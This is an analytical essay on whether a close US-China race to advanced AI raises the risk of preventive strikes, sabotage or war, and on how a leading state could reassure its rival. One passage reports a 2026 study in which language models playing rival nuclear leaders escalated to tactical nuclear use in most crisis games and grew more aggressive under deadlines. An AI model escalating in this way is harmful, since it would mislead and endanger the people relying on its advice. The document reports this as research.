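If nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they may also encourage small ones, because each side may feel safer starting a limited fight when both are confident that neither will risk a nuclear exchange. Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and scholars call it the stability-instability paradox. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly but backed opposite sides in Angola and Afghanistan. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025. A 2009 statistical study by Robert Rauchhaus found that war was much less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons, but that smaller clashes were more likely.

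The paradox is in some tension with Fearon's auction, because a limited war is tempting only if the risk of escalation is low, while a state can use that risk as a bid only if it is high enough to frighten the other side. Either could apply to Taiwan. Beijing might expect a blockade or the seizure of an outlying island to stay limited, and Washington might then raise the risk of escalation to make Beijing stop.

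In a limited war, the balance of AI power would matter again. Fearon accepts that the first country to use advanced AI well on the battlefield might take territory that its rival does not consider vital, as drones helped Azerbaijan do in Nagorno-Karabakh. He mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favor the defender, because better surveillance and targeting make crossing open ground more dangerous, and the same should apply to open water.

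He also suggests that mutual hacking could make war slightly less likely, because no commander could be sure that a complicated operation would work. That holds only if both sides are about equally good at hacking. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks and disable its rival's networks would have much less reason to hesitate. So for limited wars, near-parity in AI looks safer than a large gap, at least in hacking.

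### What governments could test

Defenders can test more of this than attackers can. A navy can use its best AI to search for its own submarines with the sensors a rival is likely to have. A government can also have AI attack an exact copy of its command network, whereas an attacker has to guess what the network looks like. If the AI kept failing in these tests as models improved, that would be good evidence for Fearon's argument. Pimpale's argument would gain support if the price of interceptors fell much faster than the price of missiles and decoys.

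It would also help to know how quickly countries adapt. A six-month lead in AI could matter much more if the other side needed three years to counter a new way of tracking missile trucks than if it needed three weeks.

No test short of war could show that a full disarming strike would work, because the strike would have to defeat every hidden weapon at once, along with any defenses the attacker didn't know about. The attacker also couldn't know in advance whether a particular leader would retaliate after losing most of the arsenal. Kugler and Zagare propose testing deterrence indirectly, by checking whether nuclear-armed countries behave differently from others. Rauchhaus's study is a test of this kind, but there are few pairs of nuclear rivals, and none has yet had a large gap in AI capability.

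Governments would keep most of their own results secret, and a navy that found its submarines easy to track would have the strongest reason to do so.

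## Would a state that is falling behind attack?

A government that could not destroy its rival's nuclear arsenal might still attack its rival's AI program. Data centers are much easier to find than submarines, and an attack could be very valuable even if it only slowed the program.

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack on a rival's AI program: laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power plants, the models themselves, and the people who build and fund them. Methods range from missile strikes and assassination to sabotage that the victim might mistake for a bug. Mueller argues that AI leads to war only if it gives a government a motive to use force and deterrence also fails, so that the government decides an attack is worth the consequences. Most writing on AI and war is about the motive.

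### What raises the pressure to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider both. Their RAND study asks whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. As the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 430* (2025), the study traces the pressure to four variables:

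- *The expected shift in power.* A state has more reason to attack if it expects to lose a lot of power, quickly and for good.
- *Whether an attack would work.* Wrecking one training run may only postpone the shift.
- *What an attack would cost.* A cyberattack might cost a few salaries, while a missile strike might start a nuclear war.
- *Whether conflict looks inevitable.* A state that expects its rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands, has less to lose by fighting now.

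Powell's condition for preventive war compares the shift in power with the damage from fighting. It assumes that victory settles the dispute and that the rising state will take whatever it can get. The RAND study is more realistic because it treats both as uncertain. Britain, for example, is further behind the United States in AI than China is, but no British government would consider bombing a data center in Virginia, because it doesn't expect the United States to threaten Britain.

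Burdette and Demelash conclude that the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think whichever country gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version's abstract still describes war as unlikely, but its comparison covers preventive attacks in general, which can include sabotage. An attack on a data center need not lead to war, so the low estimate for war is little evidence of how often states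 would sabotage each other.

### Why the leader might be the one to attack

The four variables may explain why a monopolist would be more likely to attack than a follower. A follower would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI can do, which a monopolist can observe directly. The monopolist may also expect AGI to help it find targets and block retaliation, while the follower would be attacking a country that might already be stronger.

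The nuclear record only partly supports the idea that a state will attack to stop a rival from catching up. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers wanted to use it before the Soviet Union caught up, but President Truman did not. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear program. Moscow showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike China and the United States, none of those three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

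A near-tie makes the leader's monopoly on better AI less valuable, because a few months may be too short to turn it into much power. But it also makes delaying the rival more valuable, because the delay lengthens a short monopoly by a larger proportion. If sabotage sets the rival back by a year, a three-month monopoly becomes 15 months, five times as long, while a five-year monopoly grows by only a fifth. A near-tie could therefore tempt a leader to attack, even if it would never have attacked a distant follower.

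A near-tie mostly weakens the follower's case for attacking, since the follower can expect to have AGI soon anyway. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans win the race in the belief that China would put the technology to better use. Beijing would then want American laboratories to keep working so that it could copy from them. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

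### The case that the follower would strike first

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and sees more danger before anyone has a monopoly. Treaties hold largely because other countries may punish a state that breaks them, for example by cutting off trade or military cooperation. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. A rival that understood this might choose to fight while it still could.

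Delaney's argument is strong on two of RAND's four variables, the size of the shift and the fear of what the rival would do afterward. It contains much less about whether an attack would work or what the attacker would lose, and those are the main reasons to doubt that China would attack the United States.

A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Let *r* be the chance that a state will be ruined if it does nothing, *e* the chance that an attack would remove that danger, and *n* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. Count ruin and nuclear war as equally bad. If the state attacks, its total chance of disaster is n + (1 − n)(1 − e)r. Attacking makes sense only if this is less than r, which means that

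n < er / (1 − (1 − e)r).

| Chance of ruin if the state does nothing (r) | Chance that an attack removes the danger (e) | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 12.5 percent | 10 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 12.5 percent | 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 82 percent |

Beijing would put its chance of ruin at 12.5 percent if it saw an even chance that the United States would reach superintelligence alone, an even chance that this would make the United States dominant, and an even chance that it would use its dominance to ruin China. Delaney's estimate of more than 50 percent covers only the second of these, whether sole possession would bring dominance. A Chinese government that put its chance of ruin at 12.5 percent should not launch missiles at American soil if it thought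 the risk of nuclear war was above 7 percent, and it probably would think so. It might still try covert sabotage. Only a government that was close to certain of ruin would accept the risks of an open attack.

Governments have taken large nuclear risks before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. The paper also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something as apparently harmless as training a model. Clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make superintelligence harder to dismiss and such an attack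 easier to imagine.

Such evidence may never be clear. A commenter on Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that are nearly invisible at first and grow slowly. Other governments would then react as they did when armed forces adopted computers, which no one went to war to stop. This is plausible if progress is gradual, but a fast takeoff would give governments less time to get used to each step.

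An attacker would also have to choose which project to stop. IAPS notes that independent companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. Several are close to the frontier, so if China wrecked one company's training run, the others would continue. Washington might well then take over the defense of all of them. An attack on the shared supply of chips would affect every company, but it would have to happen before the chips were in use.

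### If AGI is worth racing for, is it worth a war?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use Delaney's logic to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries. But racing for such an advantage is dangerous, because China would have an equally strong reason to stop the United States from getting superintelligence. A smaller advantage would not justify a race.

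Katzke and Futerman argue that Americans who favor racing can't assume China wouldn't dare to attack, because Chinese policy is hard to predict, especially in a race for superintelligence. China might also hold back because it thought its own chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to risk an attack, but only while the race was close. If American policy succeeded in opening up a large lead, China would lose that reason for restraint.

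The argument assumes that both governments believe the same things about superintelligence, but they may not. If the United States expected a decisive advantage and China expected a useful industrial tool, the United States could race without provoking an attack. The danger would come later, if China changed its mind or the United States decided to protect its monopoly by force.

A state that is falling behind could also sabotage its rival without going to war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and pre-emptive strikes make the situation less stable. When Root adds risks that both players share, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. These results depend on the assumed payoffs, and nobody knows what payoffs Chinese or American leaders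 would assign. But the sabotage result is consistent with the calculation above, in which a state would find low-risk, deniable attacks worthwhile under a much wider range of beliefs than open attacks.

### When the pressure would peak

The four phases in CNAS' report *Superpowers and AGI* help to separate these dangers, because a different state has the strongest motive in each.

| Phase | Who has the strongest motive to attack | What might hold it back |
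|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Neither, as long as both think they can win | The rival's project may fail by itself |
| One state is close to AGI | The follower, which may see its last chance | It may not know how close the rival is |
| Only one state has AGI | The leader, which wants to keep its monopoly | The rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Both states have AGI | Whichever expects to fall behind next | Each can use AI to repair and defend its systems |

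Delaney's argument implies that the risk of war peaks in the second phase, when the follower can still prevent a monopoly, while Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that it peaks in the third. The two are compatible if the follower is more afraid but the leader is more able to act.

In a near-tie, the second and third phases might together last less than a year. A follower would have to notice that its rival was close to AGI, agree on a response and carry it out before it reached AGI itself. Most governments take longer than that to plan a major war, although they could prepare cyberattacks years in advance. A follower only three months behind might reach AGI before its leaders had agreed on a response.

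Whether the follower attacks depends more on how long it expects the leader's monopoly on AGI to last than on how long the monopoly actually lasts. A follower that expects to catch up in three months has little reason to risk a nuclear war. But if AGI starts a takeoff in the leading country, a three-month lag in reaching AGI could become a much larger gap in capability, and the follower would know this in advance. The most dangerous moment in a near-tie is therefore probably when one country seems about to start a takeoff that the other cannot yet match.

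The danger may not end when both countries have AGI, because each new generation of AI could create another lead and another reason to attack. The two countries could go through the second and third phases several times, perhaps faster each time.

### The proposal to strike Chinese data centers

The United States could be the state that attacks because it is falling behind. In September 2026, the press reported that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, had urged Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centers if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States. The options included preventive strikes before China had finished developing AGI.

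The executive summary of the CNAS report is milder and does not mention strikes. It advises Washington to run an exercise exploring under what conditions, and how, it might block a Chinese AGI project, which could mean bombing but could also mean sabotage or tighter export controls. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes further than the press accounts and calls the idea a proposal. Proposing strikes is stronger than urging a government to consider them, though Chinese military planners may not care much about the difference.

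A strike looks least attractive when the two countries are nearly tied. If the United States were only a few months behind, it could wait or steal a copy of the Chinese system, as CNAS recommends preparing to do. Either would be far less likely than a strike to start a nuclear war. A strike would make sense only if Washington expected China's lead to grow too quickly for theft to close the gap, and expected the strike to delay the project long enough to matter. China could move the work to other data centers, and an attack would give it a strong reason to work faster.

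Open discussion of strikes also affects RAND's fourth variable, whether conflict looks inevitable. If Beijing believed that the United States would bomb a successful Chinese AGI project, it would have more reason to hide the project, and perhaps to attack American projects first. But knowing of the threat might also deter Beijing from seeking sole control, as supporters of MAIM hope.

### Power shifts that a rival cannot see

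The threat of a preventive attack can deter a state from building new weapons only if its rival can see the project. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued this in their 2014 paper "Known Unknowns." They noted that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons, rather than from economic growth that nobody controls. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, which leaves the state no reason to invest. In their model, perfect visibility leads to peace.

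A state will be tempted to start a weapons program if it has a good enough chance of keeping the program secret. Suppose it spends 10 units on the program, gains 100 if the program succeeds unnoticed, and loses 100 if the rival discovers the program and attacks. If the chance of discovery is *s*, the program's expected value is −10 + 100(1 − *s*) − 100*s*, which is positive when *s* is below 45 percent.

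The rival knows this too, so it may attack without proof. Suppose an attack would do the rival 30 units of harm but would certainly prevent a shift in power that would do it 100. It should attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the program exists. If attacking would do it only 5 units of harm, a 5 percent chance is enough, and at that level of suspicion 19 out of 20 attacks would be on a country with no program. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more often states will launch them against countries that are not arming. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program.

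AI differs from Iraq's supposed weapons because everyone knows that both countries have AI programs. A rival can't easily see how advanced those programs are, although Delaney notes that a well-placed spy could reveal a good deal. A government might therefore mistake an ordinary commercial training run for the start of a takeoff and sabotage it. Debs and Monteiro's logic suggests that such mistakes could be common, because sabotage takes few resources.

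But more visibility isn't always safer. In their model, a visible investment is one the rival can still stop in time. If Beijing could watch an American takeoff but could not stop it without going to war, a clearer view might only frighten it more.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or where their limits are. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a quicker and more open race could shorten the equivalent period for AI.

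She also expects AGI itself to help. Leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and to anticipate how a rival might interpret them. If both countries used simulations with similar assumptions, their forecasts might be more alike and they might misread each other less often.

The arithmetic behind her argument is sound. If the murky period carries a 2 percent risk of war each year, ten years of it carry a total risk of about 18 percent. Compressing those ten years into one is safer as long as the risk in that year stays below 18 percent. But speed would probably raise the yearly risk, because power would shift further before the two countries could renegotiate, and no one knows whether it would reach 18 percent.

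The larger problem is that Kreps assumes moderate openness, in which governments can at least observe test results and the scale of training. She acknowledges that a state revealing its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A faster race would strengthen the temptation to hide progress, and the fastest progress would probably come from models that companies had not released. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments cut corners when they hurry. The nuclear precedent is also ambiguous. Crises became less frequent after 1962, but by then both superpowers were building forces that could survive a first strike, which may have mattered more than any reduction in uncertainty.

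### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is or what it can do. A government that thought its rival was about to manage a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were impossible. The German leaders who worried about Russia's growing army in 1914 expected it to be too strong to fight by about 1917. The Russian state collapsed that year, in large part because of the war Germany had helped to start, so nobody can say whether the forecast would otherwise have come true. But the fear influenced Germany's decisions whether or not the forecast was right.

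The two governments seem to hold different beliefs about AGI. According to CNAS, AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. President Trump, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That slogan is poor evidence of what he would risk a war for. Still, if Washington is both ahead and more convinced that winning matters, it looks more like RAND's monopolist than like a state that is behind and afraid.

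Clark points out that if belief in powerful AI makes preventive attacks more likely, advisers who explain its importance to government leaders could increase the risk. But keeping leaders uninformed is hardly a solution, because they would then learn about a takeoff when it was already under way, with no plan and very little time. A leader who had known for years might at least have considered how badly an attack could go.

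### War games and simulations

No country has faced a rival about to reach AGI, so researchers have turned to games. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. By 2024, its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". *The Manhattan Trap* cites what appears to be the same game and says such attacks happen regularly. One explanation the game's developers give is that other states may see the deployment as a threat to their existence if no earlier treaty protects each state's autonomy.

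"Sometimes" and "regularly" describe very different frequencies, and the published lessons come from facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison. The most useful result is the reason for the attacks, because it can be tested. If a treaty that guaranteed each state's autonomy made attacks much rarer in otherwise identical games, that would support Delaney's emphasis on commitment. In the games, disruptions to semiconductor supplies also slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

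*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a scenario in a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated national security advisor leads participants in discussing how the United States should respond to an AI crisis. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. Burdette and Demelash predict this pattern, but the result is weak support for their prediction because people who believe the stakes are higher would probably recommend stronger measures in almost any exercise. The players were also only giving advice, which is limited evidence of whether a leader would order an attack.

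In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, some of which involved a power transition. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered or gave in completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A deadline is somewhat like a takeoff, because both leave the losing side no later chance to recover.

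These results are better evidence about the models than about states. The models had no cities to lose, and newer ones have since replaced them. Human officials behaved quite differently in American government war games from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Reid Pauly, who studied those games, found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, though even they knew that nobody would die. Payne's experiment will also matter if governments begin to ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, because a model that treats a closing window as a reason to escalate would be a dangerous adviser to a state that thought it was falling behind.

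## Can the leading state reassure its rival?

Organski thought parity was dangerous only when the challenger was dissatisfied, and in Powell's models a state attacks because it can't trust a stronger rival's promises. On either view, two countries could avoid war during a near-tie, or even a large shift in power, if the rising one could convince the other that it had little to fear.

### Measuring dissatisfaction

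Researchers can't observe a government's dissatisfaction directly, so they infer it from the government's behavior, usually from two weak indicators: how fast it arms and whom it chooses as allies.

Military spending tends to rise with the economy, so a measure of arming partly reflects economic growth. Suppose two states each spend 2 percent of output on their forces, and one economy grows by 8 percent a year and the other by 2. The first state's military spending will grow four times as fast, although neither government has changed its priorities. Lemke and Werner reduced this problem by counting only challengers that armed unusually fast. But if AI suddenly doubled a country's growth, its military spending would also rise sharply, even if its government had become no more hostile.

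Other researchers, including Woosang Kim, count a challenger as satisfied if its alliances resemble the dominant state's. A common score for this, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999, runs from −1 (opposite alliances) to 1 (identical ones). In its simplest form it is 1 − 2d/n, where n is the number of countries and d is the number allied with only one of the two states. In a world of 195 countries, suppose the dominant state has 50 allies and the challenger has one, which is not among the 50. They would still score 0.48, because most countries are allied with neither. If the dominant state dropped all 50 allies, the score would rise to 0.99 without any change in the challenger's alliances.

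Votes at the United Nations have the same flaw. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution that called on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. China abstained, so its vote was closer than the American one to the votes of most US allies.

The two main indicators can also contradict each other. In 1895 the United States had no allies and Britain had very few, so their alliance records were almost identical. But the United States was building a modern battle fleet, and in December President Grover Cleveland threatened Britain with war over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana.

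### Why Britain and the United States did not fight

American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, but the two countries took another generation to settle their main quarrels. Britain accepted arbitration over the Venezuelan border, and in 1899 the tribunal gave it most of the disputed land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. The Royal Navy then withdrew most of its warships from North American waters.

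Organski's explanation is that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order. That fits its attitude to the world as a whole better than its attitude to its own region, where it demanded a good deal and got most of it. Gilpin's and Powell's theories suggest instead that Britain's concessions brought the division of benefits back into line with power. Britain could make these concessions because none threatened the British Isles or India.

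Britain also had more dangerous rivals. The political scientist Christopher Layne argued in 1994 that it gave way over Venezuela because it could not spare the ships for a war with the United States while it faced France, Russia and Germany. It had no good way to defend Canada either. Kori Schake, in *Safe Passage* (2017), puts more weight on how the two countries came to see each other as similar, as Britain became more democratic and the United States more imperial.

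All of these conditions were present at once, so it is impossible to tell from this one case which of them kept the peace. Few of them apply to the United States and China, which have very different political systems and no common enemy. Concessions are possible, but Britain never had to concede anything as important to it as Taiwan is to Beijing. The closest parallel is probably the danger of war, since nuclear weapons make both countries far more vulnerable than Canada made Britain.

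Distance also protected Britain. However strong the United States became, it had no obvious way to threaten Britain's survival from across the Atlantic. Advanced AI, by contrast, might let a country do serious harm from any distance. In an AI takeoff, the leading state could also be the one gaining power. If the United States pulled further ahead, it would be the one that had to reassure China.

### What China wants from AI

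Any reassurance would have to address what Beijing wants and fears. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and schools, and are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies give away many of their models so that more people will use them, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes AI-powered robots a priority.

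Chan attributes this approach partly to a shortage of chips and money. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, do talk about AGI, and the government might become more interested in it if China had more computing power.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI is already a top priority for the Communist Party. Johnson finds AGI-linked targets in the "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025. The forum post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* describes the same plan as industrial policy aimed mainly at AI adoption, and adds that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI. But the post introduces an article from the Chinese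 military's newspaper about how AGI would change war, so at least some people in the military take the idea seriously.

Writing for CNAS, Jacob Stokes offers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a mix of all four. That seems right for a country with many companies, ministries and provinces. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. A government that shared this view would have little reason to attack over a lead of a few months.

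Official statements are also mild. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that in November Xi Jinping urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. His warning of "major setbacks" in relations was about Taiwan. These statements are weak evidence, because a government secretly racing for AGI would probably make them too.

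China's clearest grievance over AI concerns chips. Chan told the committee that American export controls pushed Beijing into a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of that market. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington may consider these sales a concession, but they also show the commitment problem on a small scale, because Beijing knows that Washington could stop them at any time.

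### Promises that a stronger state could break

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this *restraint* and describe two main obstacles.

The *power-shift problem* is that the promise must still hold after the United States has become much stronger. A $100 billion penalty for breaking it would be large today but might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. The *type-shift problem* is that a government's leaders or their aims can change. Beijing might trust one president but not the next, or fear that the same president would become more ambitious once nobody could resist.

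States often try to make their promises believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base to show that it will defend an ally |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Running the base every year |
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
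| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs would not show that the leading state is sincere. They normally work as a signal because a bluffer would be less willing to incur them. But a state that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than an honest one from not being attacked before it was ready, so it would willingly incur them too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

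A state can reassure its rival by tying its hands with a pledge not to seek domination, but only if the penalty for breaking the pledge is very large. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, an honest state and an aggressive one would both make the pledge, so it does not reveal which kind of state is making it. The pledge must therefore bind even the aggressive state, which requires a penalty greater than the value of domination. For example, an aggressive government that values domination at 1,000 units and would lose only 50 from a ruined reputation will break the pledge. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

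For a more concrete penalty, the United States could deposit many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. But Congress would be unlikely to approve a deposit large enough to matter, and a sufficiently powerful United States might be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to such a plan today.

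The leading state could also offer *foreclosure guarantees*, which would take away its ability to dominate others. For example, its missiles could disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace, or its AI systems could refuse to design certain weapons. This would be the strongest form of reassurance, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. China would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems without these limits and that later systems would keep them. Even a system that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons.

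The measures Washington could take soon are weaker. It could get AI companies to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more control over first strikes, but the law's wording would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces fought for more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only an hour.

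Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might be enough, though no single one is likely to be. They also suggest automatic penalties, citing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a serious breach unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered that mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions, which shows that even automatic penalties depend on states being willing to enforce them.

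### Why reassurance is easier when the outcome is uncertain

Reassurance is hardest if Beijing is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against China. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure, so the United States would only have to reduce China's fear enough to make waiting look better than fighting.

A simplified version of their model shows how much difference this makes. Let *a* be the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage, and *b* the chance that it would then use that advantage to end China's independence. Let *k* be the harm a preventive war would do to China, as a fraction of the harm of losing its independence. If an attack would certainly remove the danger, China does better to attack when *ab* > *k*. In the table, *k* is assumed to be 30 percent.

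| Chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage (a) | Highest chance of misuse at which China would still wait (b) |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 30 percent |
| 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 75 percent |
| 30 percent or less | 100 percent |

In the last row, the United States doesn't have to reassure China. A near-tie lowers *a*, because China might catch up before the United States could use its lead. It also shortens the time China has to trust the United States. If the lead will last six months, a promise that holds for a year may be enough, but a lead of several years requires a promise that survives a change of president. A large American lead of the kind Anthropic favors would therefore be harder to make acceptable to Beijing than a small one.

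Reassurance is much less likely to prevent sabotage. If launching a covert cyberattack would hurt China only 1 percent as much as losing its independence, China would hold back in the 40 percent case only if it put the chance of misuse at 2.5 percent or less. The United States and China are far from that level of trust. An attack that might fail would be less tempting than this calculation suggests, but one that would do China little harm could still be worth trying.

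### Combining reassurance with protection and threats

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes reassurance as one of three ways to avert an attack on an AI program.

- *Denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can hide or harden its data centers and keep spare capacity. It pays most of the cost in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever it has left exposed. Even good defenses may not discourage an attack that costs almost nothing to attempt.
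- *Punishment* makes an attack costly through the threat of retaliation. This suits missile strikes, which are easy to trace. It works less well against sabotage, because the attacker may hope that nobody will identify it.
- *Reassurance* makes peace more attractive, for instance through joint research or openness about a country's plans. Mueller thinks this works best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

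These approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed as a guarantee of good behavior. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also makes the rival more capable. Mueller therefore favors measures that support one approach without weakening the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks.

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it before responding. The Rideout strategy that RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026 relies mostly on denial. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI, whoever is ahead. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

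Rideout would reassure Washington more than it would reassure Beijing. An American government that expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centers. China would benefit, but it would still worry about what a stronger United States might do. Some countermeasures could add to that worry, especially better missile defenses, which might weaken China's ability to retaliate.

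Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because its rival may believe the claims. American companies, however, have an incentive to exaggerate, since dramatic forecasts help them raise money.

### What has followed the May 2026 meeting

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

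The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but the phrase does not fit well with Mueller's advice not to exaggerate.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, AsiaOne reported, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The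 Chinese account that Xiong edited mentions a planned "action plan" for strategic stability but not the new pledge.

An incident channel could help with misunderstandings. If a Chinese data center failed because of a bug, Washington could quickly deny responsibility, although Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. The military pledge could make it less likely that a machine starts a war by mistake. But neither measure addresses the fear that one country will use AI to dominate the other. For example, a president who ordered AI systems to disarm China would still meet the pledge's requirement for human involvement.

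All of these steps require little sacrifice, so by Patell and Guest's reasoning they are weak evidence of what either country would do with a large lead. Regular talks can still be useful, because each new government can use them to renew its predecessor's promises, and because they can lead to commitments that require more sacrifice.

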